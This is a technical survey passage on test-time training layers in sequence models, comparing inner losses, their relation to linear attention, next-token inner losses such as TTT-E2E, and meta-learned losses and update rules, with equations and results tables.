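With a dot-product loss and a fixed φ, v′ depends only on the current token, and the layer is linear attention in the full sense. With squared error, v′ also depends on what the memory already returns. In the Paris and Rome example, the first two v′ vectors are (0.30, 0.40) and (−0.15, 0.30). The second includes a correction for the first, so their sum, (0.15, 0.70), matches the delta rule's answer.

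So the theorem applies both to layers that correct their errors and to layers that only add. It shows where the loss acts but can't establish whether the correction matters.

### When outer training can absorb a reversed sign

Under the dot-product loss −f(k)·v, gradient ascent moves the weights in the same direction as gradient descent with v negated. This holds for every layer of the memory because the whole gradient is linear in v. If the outer loop replaces θ_V with −θ_V, an ascent model therefore makes exactly the same updates as a descent model with the original θ_V.

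Liu and colleagues give this explanation themselves, but they still count the result as evidence against memorization. The evidence is weak because the ascent model raises its loss on v while fitting its memory to −v, and whether to call v or −v "the value" is a matter of labeling. One would expect equal performance after retraining whether or not the layer stores associations.

θ_V can absorb a sign flip exactly only if the value is a linear function of the layer's input and nothing else uses the value. In LaCT's published pseudocode, the general layer passes values through SiLU, whose output has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.28, so negating θ_V doesn't negate the value. The language model doesn't apply SiLU to values, but it shares them with window attention, so negating θ_V would also flip the sign of the attention output.

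Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, responds to Liu and colleagues with a proof that doesn't require changing the values. Under a dot-product loss, the last layer's gradient doesn't depend on its own weights, but the gradients of the lower layers change sign when those weights do. Gradient ascent with the last layer starting at W₀ and descent with it starting at −W₀ therefore produce opposite last layers and identical lower layers at every step. Negating the component that reads the memory's output then restores the original result. The symmetry also holds with Muon, because negating Muon's input negates its output. Hu also found that ViTTT's ascent option reverses only one of the memory's two branches, so the convolution branch still used gradient descent.

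Squared error behaves differently. Ascent with the value negated gives

W_new = W + η(Wk + v)kᵀ

while descent with the original value is the delta rule, which subtracts η(Wk − v)kᵀ. The term in v is the same in both, but the term in W has the opposite sign. When the layer reads the same key again, descent has multiplied the old output by 1 − η‖k‖² and ascent has multiplied it by 1 + η‖k‖². Absorbing the sign into the values thus fixes what the layer adds and leaves what it should remove growing. The Paris and Rome example shows the effect with a step size of 0.5.

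| First column of W | Descent | Ascent with negated values |
|---|---|---|
| After the value (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.40) |
| After the value (0, 1) | (0.15, 0.70) | (0.45, 1.10) |
| After the value (0, 1) again | (0.075, 0.85) | (0.675, 2.15) |

Under gradient ascent, even the Paris value gets stronger each time Rome appears in the text. A negative step size would turn ascent back into descent, but the sigmoid in a TTT layer keeps step sizes positive. A retention gate could limit the growth.

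Hu tested this on a small scale by training classifiers with a squared-error memory. Each task had eight classes and 12 labeled examples. Over three random seeds, the descent models averaged 79.5% accuracy and the ascent models 70.4%, where guessing would score 12.5%. The outer loop made ascent work surprisingly well, but still not as well as descent. Both versions used the same settings, so tuning them separately might have changed the difference in accuracy.

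Titans and Atlas also use squared error. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to both, but did not test them because no public implementations were available. The linear-attention form may well extend, but the sign flip is not guaranteed to be harmless, because the argument that it is harmless depends on the dot product.

### How much of the layer linear attention can replace

Liu and colleagues also simplified their models one step at a time until only linear attention remained. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and a dash means the step didn't apply.

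| Change | LaCT, language | LaCT, new views | ViTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| Use a single matrix as the memory | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| Remove learned step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
| Remove Muon (ViTTT: gradient normalization) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

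They put the full model's remaining advantage over linear attention at 0.87 points of perplexity, but that figure is for the best version, which updates only the last layer. The original LaCT's advantage is 0.37 points, and in ViTTT linear attention performs slightly better than the original.

The second row is the strongest support for their view. Freezing φ removes the context-dependent feature maps, the clearest difference between these layers and linear attention, and no task got worse. Training the hidden layers in the inner loop apparently did not help these models. Nonlinear features can still be useful when the outer loop trains them. Replacing the deep memory with a matrix lowered the view synthesis score by 0.22 decibels, and Zhang and colleagues found that nonlinear memories beat larger linear ones in both view synthesis and language.

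Muon is harder to fit into the linear-attention account. Liu and colleagues' formula for LaCT applies Muon to each token's write separately and then adds the results. LaCT itself applies Muon to the accumulated gradient of a whole chunk, which gives a different result because the rescaling depends on the whole sum. A token's contribution therefore depends on the other tokens in its chunk. Removing Muon from the language model gives a true sum over tokens, but it raised perplexity by 0.83, more than any other step.

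The smaller differences deserve little weight. The table has one result per version, and the ascent and descent language models differed by 0.24 in perplexity even though reversing the sign should barely affect what a model can learn. Three of the six steps changed perplexity by less than that.

The theorem doesn't cover the original TTT layers with normalization, because their memory normalizes the output after the last matrix. It also doesn't explain what a Titans memory retrieves. Pan and Behrouz, whose Titan-Llama uses such memories, leave the retrieval mechanism to future work.

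### Removing error correction from trained TTT layers

Hu examined the models that Sun and colleagues released, which use squared error. The normalization complicates this loss. Since the memory returns k + y, where y is the normalized output, the inner loss is

½‖y − (v − k)‖² = ½‖y‖² − y·(v − k) + ½‖v − k‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the memory weights. Normalization multiplies each entry of y by a learned gain, and all the gains start at 1. While the gains are equal and the learned offset is zero, ‖y‖ is practically constant, so the first term barely depends on the weights either. That leaves only the dot-product term. A TTT layer therefore begins outer training with a squared-error loss that acts like a dot-product loss on a normalized output.

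Even then, it differs from a plain Hebbian memory. The gradient through the normalization shrinks to zero as y aligns with the target, so the memory can then stop writing. Later, outer training makes the gains unequal and moves the offset, and the current prediction starts to contribute separately to the gradient. In three trained models, Hu found that this contribution averaged 25% to 32% of the size of the whole gradient.

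Hu then changed the inner loop of two trained models without retraining them, and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change at inference | 760M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Remove the prediction from the error | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with each write restored to its original size | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Stop all memory updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
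| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

These models need their memory updates. Removing the prediction worsened results by only about 3%, but this did not fully remove error correction, because the rest of the gradient still depends on the current output through the normalization. The test also used only one text, a famous novel that may have been in the models' training data.

Small steps may be another reason for the modest effect. The median of η‖k‖² in each layer ranged from about 0.001 to 0.04. If η‖k‖² were 0.02, a plain delta rule would need about 34 writes to the same key to remove half of an old value. The normalized loss doesn't follow that rule exactly, but a correction this gradual would contribute little in windows of 2,048 tokens.

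The ascent row doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who retrained their models. Here the projections and every later layer still expected the original sign.

### An irrelevant loss, or a loss that is not the goal

Liu and colleagues' evidence could support the claim that the inner loss is irrelevant to what the layer does, or a different claim, that the layer's purpose is not to achieve a low inner loss.

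The evidence suggests that the choice of inner loss matters. The loss determines v′ and therefore what each token writes. Absolute error did clearly worse than squared error in both matched comparisons, and in Hu's small classifiers the direction of a squared-error update made a nine-point difference in accuracy. Squared error and the dot product tied, but under conditions that make their writes nearly alike.

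The second claim has much better support. Cai and colleagues write that the task loss supplies the outer learning signal, while "the associative loss determines each online write". A layer can therefore depend on the gradient of its inner loss and still perform worse when that loss falls further, as LaCT did with extra steps.

The layer may still act as a memory, since writes that add v′k′ᵀ and reads that weight each v′ by k′·q′ carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers have also long interpreted linear attention as an associative memory. The experiments rule out the simpler view that the layer copies values as faithfully as it can and that better copies always help.

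Neither paper tested whether a model can replace an outdated fact partway through a text, which is the ability squared error is supposed to add. Hu proposes such a test for trained language models. Also running it on squared-error models retrained with ascent would show whether the outer loop can make up for a memory that strengthens the old fact whenever the new one appears.

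## Using next-token prediction as the inner loss

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* showed, in experiments with extra inner steps, that a lower key-value binding loss doesn't guarantee better predictions. One remedy is to replace the separate inner loss with the outer loss, the error in predicting the next token. How much this helps depends on when a gradient step on one loss lowers another.

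### When a step on one loss lowers another

Suppose the inner loop moves the weights from W to W − η∇ℓ(W), where ℓ is the inner loss. For a small step, the outer loss L changes by about

−η∇L(W)·∇ℓ(W)

The step helps if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, which means that they point less than 90 degrees apart.

For example, suppose a memory has two weights that start at (0, 0), and the outer loss is half their squared distance from (1, 0). One possible inner loss is half the squared distance from (1, 1), and another is half the squared distance from (−1, 1). At the start, the outer gradient is (−1, 0) and the inner gradients are (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so their inner products with the outer gradient are 1 and −1.

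| Step size | Either inner loss | Outer loss after a step towards (1, 1) | Outer loss after a step towards (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Both inner losses fall by the same amounts, so we can't use them to tell which step is harmful. The helpful step can also be too large. At a step size of 0.5, it reaches a point where the inner and outer gradients are at right angles, and continuing to the minimum of the inner loss returns the outer loss to its starting value.

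Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the paper that introduced test-time training, turned this condition into a theorem. They assume that L is convex and β-smooth (its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved) and that neither gradient is ever longer than G. If the inner product exceeds some positive number ε, one inner step of size ε/(βG²) is certain to lower L. The reason is that smoothness gives

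L(W − η∇ℓ) ≤ L(W) − η∇L·∇ℓ + ½βη²‖∇ℓ‖²

With this step size, the middle term lowers the bound by more than ε²/(βG²), and the last term raises it by at most half that amount. The argument doesn't use convexity, which neural network losses lack. But it covers only one step, after which the inner product may have a different sign.

### Self-supervised steps on unfamiliar images

The 2019 method also trains an image classifier to predict whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This second task needs no human labels because the program rotates the pictures itself. The two tasks share the network's lower layers. Given a new image, the model takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classifies the image with the updated layers, and then restores them. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

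The aim was to handle distribution shift, where test images differ from training images. Sun and colleagues tested 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Across the 75 test sets, the average inner product of the gradients correlated with the drop in classification error at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. Severity may explain some of this correlation, since badly corrupted images tend to produce larger gradients and leave more room for improvement.

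On video frames, the rotation steps raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left airplanes at 70.2%. Most of the airplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and even people often can't tell whether an airplane in an empty sky is upright. The shared layers learn little about the image from a task that is too easy or has no clear answer.

A model can't check the condition, because computing ∇L requires the correct label. Later theory hasn't solved this problem. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) analyzes how many recent frames a model should train on (too few give noisy gradients, too many include outdated scenes), but it also assumes that the gradients of the two tasks are correlated. The 2019 paper led to a large literature on adapting models at test time. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and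 colleagues, 2026), much of this work concerns distribution shift, and many methods replace rotation with other signals, such as the model's confidence.

When the gradients of the auxiliary and main tasks conflict, the inner steps hurt performance on the main task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *U-TTT* that in severe cases a model can overfit the auxiliary task and forget the main one. *CTA* (2025) attributes the conflict to training one network on both tasks. It instead trains two separate networks, then trains the self-supervised one to match the features of the supervised one.

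Yang and colleagues instead use TTT layers, so the outer loop can adapt the auxiliary task to the main one. Their model, which removes noise from low-dose PET scans, beat the next-best method by 0.80 decibels on the kind of scan it was trained on, 0.67 on unseen doses and 0.94 on unseen scanners. Their claim that this design "fundamentally" prevents misaligned objectives is too strong, because the outer loop rewards alignment only on the training scans. The results on new scanners are evidence that the alignment carried over in these cases, but they don't guarantee that it will in others.

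### The label that arrives one token later

Unlike in these image tasks, a language model gets the correct answer to its last prediction as soon as it reads the next token, so it can compute the gradient of the real loss. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built their model, TTT-E2E, around this fact in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*.

TTT-E2E is a Transformer whose attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. Its memory weights are ordinary parts of the network, namely the MLP layers (which process each token on its own) in the last quarter of the blocks. The inner loss for token t is

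ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; W)

where p is the probability that the whole network gave to the token that actually came. After every 1,000 tokens, the model averages the gradients of this loss and takes one step. The attention layers, embeddings and normalization layers stay frozen, because updating them made outer training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that never changes, to protect what the model learned in training.

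The inner loss compares the model's prediction with the next token of the text, so it uses no learned keys or values. The outer loop can't change that target, but it sets the starting weights and all the frozen layers, so it still controls how a step on one token's loss affects other predictions.

Using the same loss formula in the inner and outer loops doesn't guarantee that their gradients agree. The inner step trains on text the model has already read, but it helps only if it improves predictions of the text that follows. If a document switches from French to English, the steps on the French half make French words more likely in the English half, where they no longer appear.

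### Training the starting weights for what they will become

Updating a language model on the text it reads is an older idea called dynamic evaluation, which Mikolov and colleagues pioneered. It usually starts from a model trained in the ordinary way, as if its weights would never change. For a text of two blocks with losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, ordinary training minimizes

ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₀)

TTT-E2E predicts the second block with updated weights, and its outer loop trains for that:

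ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₀ − η∇ℓ₁(W₀))

Expanding the second term for a small step gives approximately

ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₀) − η∇ℓ₁(W₀)·∇ℓ₂(W₀)

The extra term is the inner product from the alignment condition. Ordinary training does not optimize this term, while TTT-E2E favors starting weights at which a step on earlier text also improves prediction of later text.

Tandon and colleagues compared dynamic evaluation with training the starting weights to minimize the loss after updating. They used a Transformer without attention layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next one unless its weights are updated, and measured its loss at each position in 128-token texts. Dynamic evaluation lowered the loss only slightly compared with no updates. With the second method and an update after every token, the loss was almost as low as that of a Transformer with full attention.

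The outer loop trains the frozen layers through two routes. The layers help compute the prediction for the second block, and they also shape the gradient that updated the memory weights after the first block. In *Optimization Encoders*, van Herten, Ben Haddou and colleagues (2026) separate these two contributions for models that represent images and 3D shapes. First-order training, a common shortcut, keeps only the first route, so the model learns to use what the inner steps produce but not how to make those steps more useful. Van Herten and colleagues report that the shortcut typically gives much worse reconstructions. Training through both routes requires computing gradients of gradients, which also makes TTT-E2E slow to train.

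### From key-value binding to next-token loss

Tandon and colleagues also derived TTT-E2E from the other direction, starting with a key-value model and changing it step by step. All the models in the table have 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention, no memory | 2.827 |
| Key-value binding | 2.818 |
| Key-value binding, simplified reading | 2.819 |
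| Next-token inner loss, small memories in all blocks | 2.806 |
| Next-token inner loss, larger memories in the last quarter (TTT-E2E) | 2.805 |

The simplified version reads the memory before the update, using the key instead of a separate query. These changes made no real difference (Tandon and colleagues treat 0.001 as noise), which is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found when they replaced queries with keys.

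Replacing the key-value loss lowered the next-token loss by 0.013, compared with 0.009 from adding a key-value memory. These gains are small, and perplexity falls by only about 2% from the first row to the last. But the attention window covers the whole context here, so the gains are over a Transformer with full attention (the first row).

A further control suggests that the updates are responsible. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, the model never updates its weights before the context ends. In that setting, the loss was 2.825 for TTT-E2E's architecture and 2.826 for the key-value one. Updating every 1,000 tokens therefore lowered the loss by 0.020 with the next-token loss and by about 0.008 with key-value binding.

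A key-value loss is computed within one layer, whereas the next-token gradient must be backpropagated from the end of the network, so updating even a small memory in every block is slow. The model in the last row of the table has a memory five times as large (88 million weights instead of 18 million), yet it processes a prompt in half the time because the gradient passes back through only the last quarter of the blocks. The extra size gained nothing at 8,000 tokens but mattered on longer texts. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of the model's 24 layers, the model fell behind full attention as the context grew. Updating six layers was enough to keep up, and updating twelve did no better.

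### Longer contexts

Tandon and colleagues trained their largest models, which have three billion parameters, on 164 billion tokens, then adapted them to contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and tested them on books. TTT-E2E kept the same advantage over full attention at every length, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet did worse relative to full attention as the texts grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

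Much of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from the first 1,000 tokens, before it has taken a single inner step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights, W₀, only need to suit the first block, after which updated weights take over, whereas a fixed model's weights must suit every position in the text.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, read the losses off one of the published graphs and found that the gap stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens. The gap might be expected to widen if the memory were steadily learning from the text. A useful test would be to give the trained model inner steps on an unrelated document. If the advantage remained, it would have little to do with what the model had read. The results at 128,000 tokens are better evidence of learning. At that length the window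 covers only a sixteenth of the text, and the same Transformer without updates had the worst loss of all the models.

The model evidently doesn't learn exact details. In one retrieval test, it had to find a number hidden in a long passage. The table shows its accuracy next to the share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers.

| Length of text | Covered by the window | Window only | Key-value binding | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
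|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 28% | 27% | 28% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 86% |

TTT-E2E retrieves the number about as often as the number falls inside the attention window, which suggests that its memory weights contribute nothing to this task. Key-value binding does no better, although its inner loss directly rewards storage. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression. A random number helps predict almost nothing else in a book, and its gradient is averaged with those of about 1,000 other tokens. The model with the lowest average loss can therefore still be a poor choice for looking up a reference number.

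The other drawback is slow training at short context lengths. On an H200 chip, TTT-E2E trained 3.4 times slower than full attention at a context length of 8,000 tokens, where most training takes place, but 1.2 times faster at 128,000. A custom implementation of attention would help, because a standard fast one doesn't support gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues also propose starting from an ordinary trained Transformer, but haven't tried it.

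### Training on its own output

TTT-E2E continues to learn while generating text. Once it has generated enough tokens to fill a block of 1,000, it takes an inner step on them, just as it does with input text.

The next-token loss means something different here, because the model chose the "correct" answers itself. If it samples each token x from its own probabilities p(x), the expected gradient is zero:

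Σₓ p(x)∇log p(x) = ∇Σₓ p(x) = 0

The last equality holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected gradient on text sampled from the model is therefore zero. Any particular sample still changes the weights, making the tokens the model picked more likely. This could help keep a story consistent, but it would reinforce an invented fact just as readily. Many applications also sample likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities specify. The expected gradient is then no longer zero, and the updates further raise the probability of tokens that were already likely.

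In a limited test, Tandon and colleagues gave the three-billion-parameter models 8,000 tokens from books, had them write another 8,000, and measured how well a separate model, Qwen3-8B, could predict the new text. TTT-E2E's text was easier to predict than full attention's, and about 20 samples looked reasonable on inspection. Predictability is a weak measure of quality because repetitive text is also easy to predict, and 8,000 tokens allow only about eight update steps on the model's own writing. Long chains of reasoning would be a harder test, but these models were not trained to produce them.

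### Next-token targets for released models

TTT-E2E takes a lot of compute to train, so other researchers have tried to add memory weights to existing models. In-place test-time training (Feng et al.) reuses the last matrix of selected MLP layers as the memory. Its inner loss is still a local dot product, but the target depends on upcoming tokens.

After 35 billion tokens of further training, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the memory scored 78.7 on the RULER retrieval benchmark at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3 for the same model given the same training without the memory. At 128,000 tokens the scores were 77.0 and 74.8, and at 4,000 the memory made the model slightly worse. Feng and colleagues also trained models from scratch with sliding-window attention, and there the memory raised the RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9 to 26.8. TTT-E2E, by contrast, failed to retrieve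 anything from outside its window. Feng and colleagues' memory may do better because it stores what followed each token, but the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

TTT-NTP, from Ouyang and colleagues, uses the same matrices but takes its target from the model's own vector at the next position:

vₜ = P hₜ₊₁

Here hₜ₊₁ is the input to the same MLP layer one token later, and P is a learned projection. Despite the name, the inner loss isn't next-token cross-entropy. Ouyang and colleagues considered using it, but its gradient would have to pass through every adapted layer, and the layer could no longer compute its updates in parallel. The outer loop trains both P and the layers that produce hₜ₊₁, so it can still shape the target, which it can't do in TTT-E2E.

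The method also uses different inner losses in training and in use. During training, the memory adds up the writes vₜkₜᵀ of the dot-product loss. When the finished model reads a prompt, it instead solves for the change to the matrix that best fits up to 8,192 of the prompt's tokens under squared error, with a penalty on large changes. When a single dot-product write over the whole prompt replaced this fit, the Llama-3.1-8B model's average RULER score was only 12.6, compared with 55.8 for the released model and 59.7 for the full method. Unlike the squared-error fit, the dot-product write does not correct for overlapping keys, so the most common keys dominate it.

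On LongBench-v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama's accuracy by 5.6 points.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.6% | 26.5% |
| Further training, no memory | 29.3% | 27.4% |
| In-place test-time training | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| TTT-NTP | 31.2% | 30.2% |

Further training alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points. The remaining 1.9 points amount to four questions out of 215. Each question has four options, so the released model was hardly better than guessing. The test also cut the middle out of documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

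The RULER results are stronger. TTT-NTP raised Llama's average from 55.8 to 59.7, while in-place training lowered it to 51.8. The matched model, trained further without a memory, scored 49.9, almost ten points below TTT-NTP. TTT-NTP also improved the other three models tested by 2.9 to 4.1 points over their released versions. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gains to the next-position target, but in this comparison only TTT-NTP had the squared-error solution. Their comparison on the Qwen model, which changed only the target, better supports that claim.

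### Whether predicting the text is the right exercise

Even a perfect match between the inner and outer losses helps only with next-token prediction, and people rarely use a language model just to continue a document. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* changes only the outer loss. During post-training, the model has to answer questions about earlier text, and the gradients from those answers train the layers that are frozen at test time to write information into memory that helps answer such questions.

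*Cartridges* (2025) changes the inner task by training a small cache on artificial conversations about a long document, so that the cache can stand in for the document. The training target is the full next-token probability distribution that the same model produces with the document in its context. With the same amount of artificial data, this objective improved accuracy on questions about medical records by 3.7 points. Generating the conversations and training on them takes far more computation than one pass over the document, so the method suits documents that people consult repeatedly.

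Lee and colleagues suspect that any prescribed inner loss limits a model. Their model periodically pauses to reprocess recent text, up to three more times, and revises its stored keys and values without a prescribed loss. On unfamiliar code, its lead over the same model without these extra passes grew as it read more, whereas TTT-E2E's lead over its own baseline stayed steady. They suggest that gradient descent on next-token loss may be too rigid for learning from a few examples, and cite evidence that it helps memorization more than mathematical reasoning.

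Lee and colleagues' comparison can't establish this, because the two models differ in size, training data and attention, and TTT-E2E takes only one inner step per block. They point out another imbalance, which favors TTT-E2E. They estimate that at 8,000 tokens, a three-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model stores about 50% more data per text than its baseline, while their own method adds nothing to the stored keys and values. A fair test would give both methods the same network, storage and number of passes over each block.

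## Inner losses and update rules that training discovers

If Lee and colleagues are right that a prescribed inner loss limits a model, the outer loop could learn the loss as well as the targets. Researchers tried this on small models years before TTT layers appeared, and some also learned the update rule. Ordinary Transformers can also acquire a form of inner learning that nobody designed. The group that found it later turned its objective into a hand-written formula.

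### A neural network as the loss

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, replaced the loss formula with a small network M_φ that has two hidden layers of 40 units. For supervised tasks, its inputs are the correct answer y and the prediction f_θ(x) of the model in training, and its output is a single number. One round of outer training has five steps:

1. Start the model at random weights θ and draw some examples (x, y).
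2. Compute the learned loss M_φ(y, f_θ(x)).
3. Take an inner step, θ_new = θ − α∇_θM_φ(y, f_θ(x)).
4. Evaluate the updated model with an ordinary task loss L, such as squared error.
5. Take a gradient step on L(θ_new) with respect to φ.

When a new task arrives, φ stays frozen and the model trains with steps 2 and 3 alone.

The parameters φ affect L only through the inner step, so the chain rule gives, for each parameter φᵢ,

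dL/dφᵢ = −α∇L(θ_new) · ∂/∂φᵢ[∇_θM_φ]

The last factor is how much the inner gradient changes when φᵢ changes. Outer training therefore aligns the inner gradient with the task gradient evaluated after the inner step. The inner product of these two gradients determines whether a test-time step helps, and the outer loop can now increase it by adjusting the inner loss.

This formula uses only the gradient of M_φ, so a learned loss doesn't have to be low when the prediction is correct. Its value may not measure error at all.

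A two-parameter loss for a matrix memory makes this concrete:

ℓ_φ(W) = ½φ₁‖Wk‖² − φ₂(Wk)·v

With φ₁ = φ₂ = 1, this is the half-squared error apart from a constant, and with φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1 it is the dot-product loss. The inner step is

W_new = W − η(φ₁Wk − φ₂v)kᵀ

Learning φ₂ adds nothing, because the value projection can already rescale v. But φ₁ controls how strongly a write erases what the memory returns for the key. If a later read uses the query q and has outer gradient g, this write contributes

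dL/dφ₁ = −η(k·q)(g·Wk)

which is zero while the memory is empty. The outer loop can learn how much to erase only by training through at least two writes. It could also learn a harmful value. If φ₁ became negative, each write would amplify the old content under its key, as gradient ascent on squared error does.

Bechtle and colleagues trained their loss network on a single sine-fitting task, then used it to train models on ten new tasks. The models learned faster than with squared error. The step size was 0.001 for both losses, so some of the gain may come from the learned loss simply being steeper.

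Bechtle and colleagues also learned a loss for a model with one parameter, the frequency ω in sin(ωx). Squared error has many local minima in ω, and gradient descent tends to get stuck in them. During outer training, they used the squared distance from ω to the true frequency as the task loss. The learned loss never received the true frequency as an input, yet it had a single minimum, and gradient descent on it recovered the true frequency. A learned loss can thus retain information that is available only during outer training.

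In simulated robot control, the learned loss needed about a fifth as many samples as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to reach 80% of the target performance. It also worked for policy networks with different numbers of layers.

### Losses evolved over whole training runs

Bechtle and colleagues found that updating φ after every inner step worked better than backpropagating through many steps at once. However, this way of training doesn't reward the loss for progress that takes many steps. In one of their tests, a car with a weak engine has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The learned loss failed at this until the team supplied intermediate goals during outer training.

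Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, had instead trained a loss on the final result of a whole training run. An agent's final score is not an explicit function of φ, so they couldn't compute a gradient through the run. They used evolution strategies, which need only the scores:

φ ← φ + (δ/Vσ) Σᵥ F(φ + σεᵥ)εᵥ

Each εᵥ is a random vector, σ sets the size of the perturbation, δ is the step size, and F is the average final score of agents trained from scratch with the perturbed loss. The sum moves φ towards the perturbations that produced the best agents. The search ran for 5,000 rounds, each with V = 64 perturbations and 256 training runs. For the first 500 rounds, the agents trained on a mixture of the learned loss and a hand-written loss, with the hand-written share shrinking to zero.

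The loss network takes the agent's recent history of states and actions as input. In several environments it received no rewards when training new agents, yet those agents still learned faster than PPO agents that did receive rewards. Houthooft and colleagues acknowledge that PPO has trouble when each update uses as few samples as theirs did.

They also tested transfer. In outer training, a simulated ant had to reach goals on its right. New ants trained with the evolved loss also learned to reach goals on the left, while a recurrent policy from a rival meta-learning method kept walking the wrong way. This transfer is modest. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) points out that only the goal changed, not the environment, and the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the method as effective for a small family of tasks at a time.

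A worse problem appeared when Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss over runs of 128 policy updates and then used it for 1,536. Performance declined past 128 updates and eventually collapsed. They fixed this by starting the inner runs during outer training from policies that earlier runs had produced, so the loss also had to work for agents that were already well trained. A memory layer runs the same risk when it reads texts longer than those it was trained on. DeltaNet's learned step sizes showed a milder form of this problem on long tables.

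The thesis *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that early learned losses let models learn from fewer samples and reach better final performance than hand-written ones. It also reports that a learned loss transfers easily to new models and tasks, but that many loss networks are hard to interpret and people still have to choose their structure in advance.

### Learned weights for a language model's practice problems

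Kaya and Rui (2026), in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, apply a limited version of loss learning to a language model with eight billion parameters. Given a math problem, the model generates practice problems with solutions, trains briefly on them, and then attempts the original problem. During outer training, a scorer network gives each practice problem a weight sᵢ, and the inner loss is

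Σᵢ sᵢℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is an ordinary supervised loss on the i-th practice problem. For one plain gradient step of size α, the outer loss L changes with each weight at the rate

dL/dsᵢ = −α∇L(θ_new)·∇ℓᵢ(θ)

A practice problem should therefore get more weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradient on the real problem. Kaya and Rui take two inner steps and differentiate through both. They use the resulting derivatives to train the scorer and to reward the model for generating useful practice problems.

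| Method | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6% |
| Practice on problems from the training set | 41.2% |
| Practice on self-generated problems, no outer training | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the math problems directly | 49.1% |
| Full method | 59.0% |

At test time, the finished model generates six practice problems and trains on them with equal weights instead of the learned ones. Its inner loss is therefore a standard formula applied to data that the model has learned to generate. The outer objective also rewards solving problems directly, and Kaya and Rui don't report how the trained model performs without its test-time update. The 12.4-point gain over practice without outer training may therefore come partly from the model simply becoming better at math.

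### A gradient write against a learned write

*Metalearned Neural Memory* (Munkhdalai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct comparison between a fixed and a learned update. Its design resembles a TTT layer. A recurrent controller reads the input and produces keys, values and a step size, and the memory is a three-layer network with 100 units per layer. The model has two versions, which write to this memory differently.

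The version called MNM-g takes one gradient step on the mean squared error between the memory's outputs and the values. In the other version, MNM-p, each layer l of the memory has a small helper network qₗ, which predicts from the value v what that layer's activations should be:

z′ₗ = qₗ(v)

The layer then changes its own weights Mₗ by

Mₗ ← Mₗ − βₗ(zₗ − z′ₗ)zₗ₋₁ᵀ

where zₗ is the layer's actual activation, zₗ₋₁ is its input and βₗ is a learned step size. The outer loop trains the helper networks. No error has to travel backwards through the memory, so all layers can update at the same time, and outer training no longer requires gradients of gradients.

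This write is the delta rule applied separately in every layer, although Munkhdalai and colleagues call it gradient-free. It is a gradient step on ½‖zₗ − z′ₗ‖², except that it omits the derivative of the activation function. The outer loop learns the targets for the hidden layers, but the designers chose the squared-error form of the correction. They also added a squared-error term to the outer loss, which directly trains the memory to return the right value after a write. The outer loss for TTT layers has no such term.

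They tested both versions on bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks, and counted a task as failed if the error exceeded 5%.

| Model | Mean error | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable Neural Computer (an earlier memory model) | 12.8% | 8.2 |
| Gradient write (MNM-g) | 3.2% | 1.3 |
| Learned write (MNM-p) | 0.55% | 0.08 |

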